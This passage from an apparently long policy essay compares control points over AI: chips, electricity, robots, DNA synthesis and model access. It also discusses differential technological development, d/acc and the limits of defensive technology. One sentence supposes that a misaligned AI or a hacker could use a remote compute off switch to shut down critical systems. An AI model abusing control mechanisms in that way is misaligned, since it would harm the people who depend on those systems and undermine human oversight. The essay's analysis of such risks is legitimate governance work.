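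METR found in November that the length of software task that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model ten months behind the leading ones could handle tasks only about a seventh as long. A lab that discovers a dangerous capability has perhaps a year to warn banks, vaccine makers and software companies before everyone has it.

China may soon also have some control over this lag. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would therefore do little to slow the spread of models at first. But because the best open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing could delay free access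 to new capabilities worldwide if it began refusing those licences.

### Five control points compared

| Input | Who holds it | How visible it is | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers, cloud companies and the governments that license exports | High for factories and large clusters, low for single chips and remote use | 5–10 years for the largest training runs, 1–2 years for any one capability |
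| Electricity | Utilities, regulators and local voters | Very high for large sites | As long as AI needs large sites, though developers can split training between them |
| Robots | Manufacturers, the largest of them Chinese | High for factories, low for robots already sold | Perhaps ten years, then mostly through software updates |
| DNA synthesis | DNA suppliers and makers of desktop machines | High for orders, low for work on older desktop machines | 5–10 years, or longer if every new machine has to check its jobs |
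| Model access | The company that runs the model | High to that company, low once the weights are public | 8–15 months after the first model with the capability |

The inputs also differ in how selectively they can be withheld, which is easier to be sure of than the durations, which are rough judgments. A company that controls access to a model can refuse a request for help with a virus and still answer one about a vaccine. A DNA supplier can be almost as selective. Cutting off electricity or chips stops everything a customer does, good or bad. Unfortunately, model access is the most precise of the five control points but also the one that disappears soonest.

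It is hard to say how much control robots give over AI, because hardly anyone has tried to regulate AI through them. Once there are millions of robots, any company that can update their software will have a great deal of power, and so will anyone who breaks into that company's systems.

### Abundance and control

Many of the changes that would help AI transform the economy would also make it harder to control. Cheap desktop DNA machines would save researchers days of waiting, but they would also let a would-be attacker avoid DNA suppliers. If more countries had advanced chip factories, chips would be cheaper and the closure of one factory would do less damage, but export controls would require persuading many more governments.

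An input can become more plentiful and still be controllable, because control depends more on the number of suppliers and the smallest useful scale than on the total amount. If TSMC tripled its output, chips would become plentiful but remain a control point, because TSMC would still be a single company. Likewise, a government can still identify the sites that use hundreds of megawatts after its country's electricity supply doubles. The worst change for control is one that lets a small group make the input for itself, as a desktop synthesiser does. However, keeping suppliers few to preserve control lets them charge high prices and gives them great influence over the rules.

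### Who controls the controllers

A government that can deny compute to terrorists can also deny it to journalists, opposition parties or foreign companies that compete with its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute could entrench authoritarian governments, that companies could capture the regulator, and that monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets. A hacker or a misaligned AI might also use a remote off switch to shut down computers that people depend on.

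Companies, too, can abuse a control point or fail to use it. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, including chips that smugglers buy. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill. A lab that controls access to the only model with some valuable ability could favour its own businesses over those of its customers.

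Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting the controls to very large clusters, using them only for risks that people have to prevent in advance, and reviewing them regularly. The size limit would protect most people's privacy, because leading models aren't trained on home computers. It would protect much less against political abuse, because a few large clusters may be what a government wants to control.

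Splitting the power would help more. The AI Overwatch Act would split it slightly by letting Congress block export licences that the president's officials want to grant. A more ambitious proposal would have chips start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No government could then start a dangerous run alone, but each party could veto a rival's medical research as easily as a weapon.

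## Differential technological development

Controls on chips, DNA and models mostly gain time, and the value of that time depends on what people develop during it. Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first. The strategy is hard to apply to technologies that complement AI because most of them can both protect and endanger people.

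### From leaky bans to the order of arrival

Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop if it doesn't need rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban can be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few secret producers do limited harm, but one breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments can still influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

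The argument assumes that people will eventually build most of what is possible and useful. Bostrom later called this the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg notes that this can't be literally true, since there are more possible machines than anyone could ever build. But if it is roughly true, delaying a dangerous technology doesn't remove the danger, and how much the delay helps depends on how well people prepare during it.

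The order of inventions is often an accident. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as it makes sense to lock a door even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that public opposition kept engineers from developing some kinds of nuclear technology simply by making them expensive.

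Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he worried about faster computer hardware. In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted it for research funders and regulators, in what they believed was the first academic article to set it out fully. They found that it works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing, and that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the strategy, but most people still use the old name.

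Sandberg also argues that having many independent decision-makers makes it harder to stop a bad technology and easier to start a good one. If 30 laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is a 60% chance that at least one goes ahead. Likewise, if 30 funders each have a 3% chance of noticing a neglected defence, there is a 60% chance that at least one funds it.

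### Three ways to make a technology safer

Sandbrink and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks so that nobody could use them without a code. Sandberg reports that military resentment slowed the work for years, and that the codes may have been all zeros. Safety features added late often work badly, which is one reason to develop them early.

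A defensive technology limits the damage from a dangerous technology without changing that technology. A seat belt, for example, makes a crash less deadly without slowing the car.

A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Solar power is also the best-measured success of differential technological development. Governments and researchers supported it while it was still too expensive to compete. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by about 89%. But solar power took decades to become cheap, and there may be less time to address the risks of AI.

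### Technologies that arrive together

Bostrom's 2014 book describes a complication he calls technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step.

His example is brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises the argument, emulations might be safer than AI because people understand human minds better and an emulation would inherit human values. But the research needed to build one could teach people enough about the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without inheriting human values.

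Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if ordinary AI comes first, 10% if emulation does and 30% if neuromorphic AI does. If speeding up brain research gives emulation a 40% chance of coming first and neuromorphic AI a 60% chance, the risk rises to 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%). The risk falls below 20% only if emulation has a more than 50% chance of coming first. Even if emulation did come first, people would probably build AI later and face a second transition.

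AI's complements also have couplings, because advancing a beneficial use can advance a harmful one. A robot that can run a vaccine laboratory could also run a weapons laboratory, and a program that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

### Why the combination matters

Complements make a technology more valuable to everyone, including attackers. Suppose a million people have the training to use a dangerous biological design, one in 100 of them can get the design, and one in ten could get the DNA from a supplier. If these chances are independent, 1,000 people can get both. An AI tool that makes designs ten times easier to get raises that number to 10,000. But if screening lets only one in 1,000 people get the DNA, the same tool raises the number from 10 to 100. So a tool that is reckless to release today could be tolerable once every supplier screens its orders.

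Defences can also be complements. Suppose each person with a new virus infects two others. If cleaner air prevents 30% of infections, each person still infects 1.4 others, and the outbreak grows. If masks and staying at home then prevent 30% of the remaining infections, the number drops to 0.98, and the outbreak shrinks. A funder that tested either measure alone might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

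*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) similarly argues that the danger of a catastrophic technology depends on which defences already exist. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Long-range missiles are more dangerous if many countries have them before anyone has built a missile shield. Nielsen also warns that some technologies may have no defence, in which case the only protection is not to develop them.

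Sandberg thinks the strategy is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and hard to predict. That is a good reason not to apply the strategy to AI as a whole. Chips, robots and vaccines are easier to judge separately.

### Four questions about speeding up a technology

Before speeding up one of AI's complements, a government or funder should ask:

- Does it bring forward a dangerous capability?
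- Does it bring forward a defence?
- Does it enlarge an overhang?
- Does it remove a control point?

A "yes" to the question about defence counts in the technology's favour, and a "yes" to any other question counts against it. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one large effect can outweigh three small ones.

The gap between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of a defence against it matters more than either date. If the capability would arrive in 2029 and the defence in 2031, people are exposed for two years. A technology that brings the capability forward by six months and the defence by eighteen months cuts the exposure to one year.

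*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a defence can also be late without falling further behind. If a new model appears every three months and safeguards take six months to develop, the safeguards will always be two models behind. The gap widens only if models advance faster than the safeguards improve.

The table gives rough answers for seven technologies.

| Technology | Danger sooner? | Defence sooner? | Larger overhang? | Control point lost? | Case for speeding it up |
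|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Somewhat | If power is late | If more companies can make them | Weak |
| Electricity | Somewhat | Somewhat | Usually smaller | Slightly | Unclear |
| Robots | Yes, but later | Somewhat | If bodies outpace software | Yes, the need for human workers | Weak |
| Biological design tools | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Weakens DNA screening | Unclear |
| Biological defences | Rarely | Yes | No | Rarely | Strong |
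| Software security | Sometimes | Yes | If fixes are slow | No | Strong if fixes keep up |
| AI for safety research | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No | Unclear |

### Chips, electricity and robots

More chips let labs train larger models and run more AIs as researchers, which brings forward nearly every danger that depends on a leading model. More chips would also ease the shortage for safety researchers, but labs could do that by reserving chips they already have. Making more chips is therefore a poor way to help safety. Some chip features, however, deserve more funding, such as secure location checks, which would make chips easier to control without making AI more capable.

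The effects of new electricity supply depend a lot on who gets it. A faster grid connection for a data centre lets a lab use chips that might otherwise sit idle, which reduces the overhang but also brings forward whatever the lab does with them. The effect on AI was probably small in 2026, when memory chips were the tighter limit. *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that solar panels and batteries make places more resilient. A hospital with its own panels and batteries can run for longer after an attack on the grid. This kind of power is worth speeding up, but it is uncertain whether new power in general raises or lowers AI risk.

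Robots could make medicines, run laboratories and care for patients, and a country with more of them could rebuild faster after a disaster. One commenter on *Superintelligence 27* suggested that visible progress in robotics might make the public take AI risk more seriously. But general-purpose robots would end AI's dependence on human workers, and millions of them could already be in place when better software arrives. If people want robots for a particular defensive purpose, such as running a vaccine factory, specialised machines would provide most of the benefit with much less risk of this kind.

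### Biological design tools and defences

Biological design tools could help scientists find vaccines and treatments in days, but the same methods could produce dangerous sequences that a screener's list doesn't include. Laboratory work limits both uses, though perhaps not equally. A vaccine must go through trials and be manufactured before it protects anyone, while an attacker doesn't need approval. But companies and governments have far more laboratories than attackers do. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the sensible course is to improve screening first, then develop the tools while limiting access to the riskiest ones.

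Biological defences do much better on the four questions. Cleaning indoor air works against viruses that nobody has identified yet, and filters are almost useless to an attacker. Air cleaning also meets Sandberg's conditions for a technical fix, because it acts directly on the problem, people can measure whether it works, and it improves on existing equipment.

Pathogen monitoring, for example by testing wastewater, mostly gains time. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier lets health authorities respond when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. This helps only if they act, so monitoring needs complements too, such as stocks of masks and factories that can switch to a new vaccine.

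Vaccines need more care. Some research makes viruses more transmissible in order to prepare for them, and an accident could cause the pandemic it is meant to prevent. Researchers have also proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which Sandberg lists as an obvious security risk. Nielsen adds that a country could vaccinate its own people before launching a biological attack. He still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, and he is right, particularly about vaccines that countries share and that protect against whole families of viruses.

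### Software security

AI can find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) concludes that the important question is whether defenders can use such a capability before harmful uses spread. Companies that control the best models can help defenders by giving software makers access first, in the year or so before open-weight models catch up.

If AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, it creates a backlog that attackers can exploit. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in widely used programs and engineers can fix 200. After a year, 9,600 flaws remain unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of them. It would be better to spend more of the available money on writing, testing and installing fixes, or on rewriting old programs in ways that rule out whole classes of error, since attackers gain very little from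 that work.

Encryption is a good example of defenders starting early. A powerful quantum computer could break most of today's encryption, so Google, the American National Security Agency and others are working on replacements before anyone has built such a computer. They can do this because the danger is specific and mathematicians could describe it in advance. Most dangers from AI are much less well defined.

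### AI that works on safety

AI could do much of the research on making AI safe. The best models are the most useful for this work, but also for making AI more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. Researchers can automatically check whether a new training method improves test scores, but not whether a model would behave well after it gained real power.

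Suppose a safeguard would take 12 months to develop and the capability that needs it would take 15, so the safeguard would be ready three months early. If AI makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the capability takes five months and the safeguard takes six. The safeguard is now a month late, which leaves people less safe even though AI sped up safety research.

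A lab can change this by assigning more of its AI researchers and chips to safety. With three times as much safety work from AI, the safeguard might take three months. Whether the effect is good or bad therefore depends less on the technology than on how the lab divides it between safety and other work, so outsiders should pay attention to that division. A lab's promise to use AI for safety research means little if it uses the same AI mostly to develop its next model.

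### Money and results so far

Several organisations now deliberately fund defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for it in 2024. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. In biology, Sentinel Bio works on DNA screening.

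Software security has the clearest measured results. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. This shows that automatic repair can work, and the models have improved a great deal since. But the contest didn't test whether companies would install the repairs or whether attacks would become less common.

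Results elsewhere are mostly signs of activity. Buterin's list of progress in 2024 includes open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air and a day of talks for researchers from different fields. These are encouraging, but none of them measures whether risk has fallen. Funders could collect better evidence quite cheaply, for example by cleaning the air in randomly chosen schools and counting sick days, or by recording how long hospitals take to install urgent software fixes.

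### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin proposed his own version of the strategy in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to direct its development. He calls his approach "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means building technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

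He thinks each part is necessary. Decentralised technology that favours attackers leads to constant danger, until somebody takes power by promising protection. Defence under central control is risky because central authorities can be wrong. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air. Slowing all technology gives up large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

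The democratic part is in tension with control points such as DNA screening and chip controls, which depend on having few suppliers. Buterin imagines one future in which any modern medical facility can make a new vaccine from open-source instructions. This would help greatly in a pandemic, but equipment that can make any vaccine may also be able to make something harmful. It would need built-in checks, and someone would have to decide what they block.

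Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years. If they are right, there isn't time to build all these defences, and governments have to slow dangerous AI as well. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do serious damage. This would give owners a reason to improve security, but it could ruin a small hospital that had done its best to protect its equipment.

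If liability isn't enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't single out a company or country.

This would work only if manufacturers started early. If the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the component from now on, the new chips would provide 60% of the total after one year and 90% after about two and a half. Most of the proposal's value therefore depends on a decision made years before the emergency. This makes it a good example of differential technological development applied to a single product.

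### Telling defence from attack

Nielsen's main objection is that people often can't agree on which technologies are defensive. A good shield against nuclear missiles protects a country, but it might also make that country more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation, and its rivals know this. Nielsen finds similar disagreements about brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with AI or let companies influence their thoughts. He worries that funders will pay for things that make the world more dangerous.

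Even experts can misjudge how research will be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers.

These examples are a strong argument against confident long-range planning, but a weaker one against applying the strategy to technologies that already exist. Sandberg thinks effects are easier to predict when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Nielsen himself accepts that aircraft safety and fire-resistant building materials clearly reduce risk. He recommends regular reviews by independent people with different views, which is sensible and doesn't cost much. Funders should start with cases almost everyone agrees on, such as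 air cleaning.

### Building the defence from the danger

Sometimes a defence requires a technology that is itself dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up, because it could help people defend themselves against self-copying nanomachines. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Many people who now support differential technological development want to slow AI down, so the same principle has led to opposite conclusions.

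Bostrom's argument still has some force. Suppose that without advanced AI, other dangers such as engineered pandemics carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that safe AI would remove this risk. Delaying AI by ten years then adds about 2 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI itself by more than that. Waiting is clearly better if AI's own risk is at least 10% and careful work during the delay could halve it, but not if the extra time would achieve nothing.

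AI companies similarly argue that they must build advanced models to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for the narrow problem of aligning one company's model, but he thinks the work can be destabilising because it also helps other people build capable models that nobody has aligned. He has nevertheless come to think it plausible that defending the world will require superintelligence. A reasonable compromise is to use existing models for defensive work before building stronger ones. A lab has a weaker excuse for rushing to its next model while it can still find safety uses for its current one.

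### Profit and rivalry

Markets provide plenty of safety when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. Nielsen's example is the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet. Three crashed within a year, its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. This process, which he calls a safety loop, works badly when the harm falls on strangers, takes years to appear or is hard to measure, as is true of most catastrophic risks from AI.

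Suppose an office owner can install air filters for $10,000. The owner gains $4,000 from fewer sick days, while visitors and other people in the city gain $20,000. The filters are worth buying overall, but the owner won't buy them without a subsidy or a rule. Companies therefore can't be relied on to act alone, but modest public spending can achieve a lot. Sandberg notes that academic researchers readily follow funding, and that new money for good research meets less resistance than cuts to risky research.

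Rivalry between countries is harder to fix. Sandberg expects the strategy to fail where each side sees the other's gain as its own loss. Buterin points out that safety laws usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a leading military power might strike early if it expected its rivals to build defences that would end its advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to sabotage the AI projects of a rival that seems close to dominance, and they think this threat could keep the peace.

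Countries can avoid much of the problem by choosing defences that don't threaten anyone, such as clean air in schools, over those that weaken a rival's ability to retaliate, such as missile shields. It also helps to share defences. Rivals might be suspicious if one country alone had a vaccine against every flu virus, but they would have little reason to fear a vaccine that everyone can get. Fixes to open-source software are even easier to share, since rival countries run many of the same programs.

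### When defence can't keep up

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work against every kind of catastrophic weapon. If there are five kinds, and the chance of finding an adequate defence against each is 90%, the chance of finding all five is only 59%. This is a good argument against depending on defence alone, but defences are still worth building, since four good ones are much better than none, and the paper accepts that they could avoid some risks.

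The speed of progress is the more serious problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect those efforts. If the weapons technologies double in power every three years, the risk that a country builds a bomb within ten years is 17%. If they double in just over two years, it is 26%. A large, early investment in detection cuts these risks to about zero and 13%, respectively. But if the weapons technologies double every seven months, the risk is 39% even with that investment.

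The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a risk of zero is not credible, but the overall pattern is more convincing. Funding detection helps a great deal against a slowly growing threat and much less against a fast one. Against a fast threat, it may be necessary to slow the threat itself or reduce countries' reasons for wanting the weapons.

Slowing a technology's spread can also make defences easier to develop. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows how to add this effect to a model of adoption, by assuming that harms are harder to fix once more people use the technology. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a fix while few people use the technology, but only a 5% chance once everyone does. After five years, the chance of having found one is 67% with limited use and 23% with wide use. If extra funding doubles the yearly chances, these figures rise to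 92% and 41%. In this example, limiting use helps more than extra funding, and doing both helps more than the sum of the separate gains.
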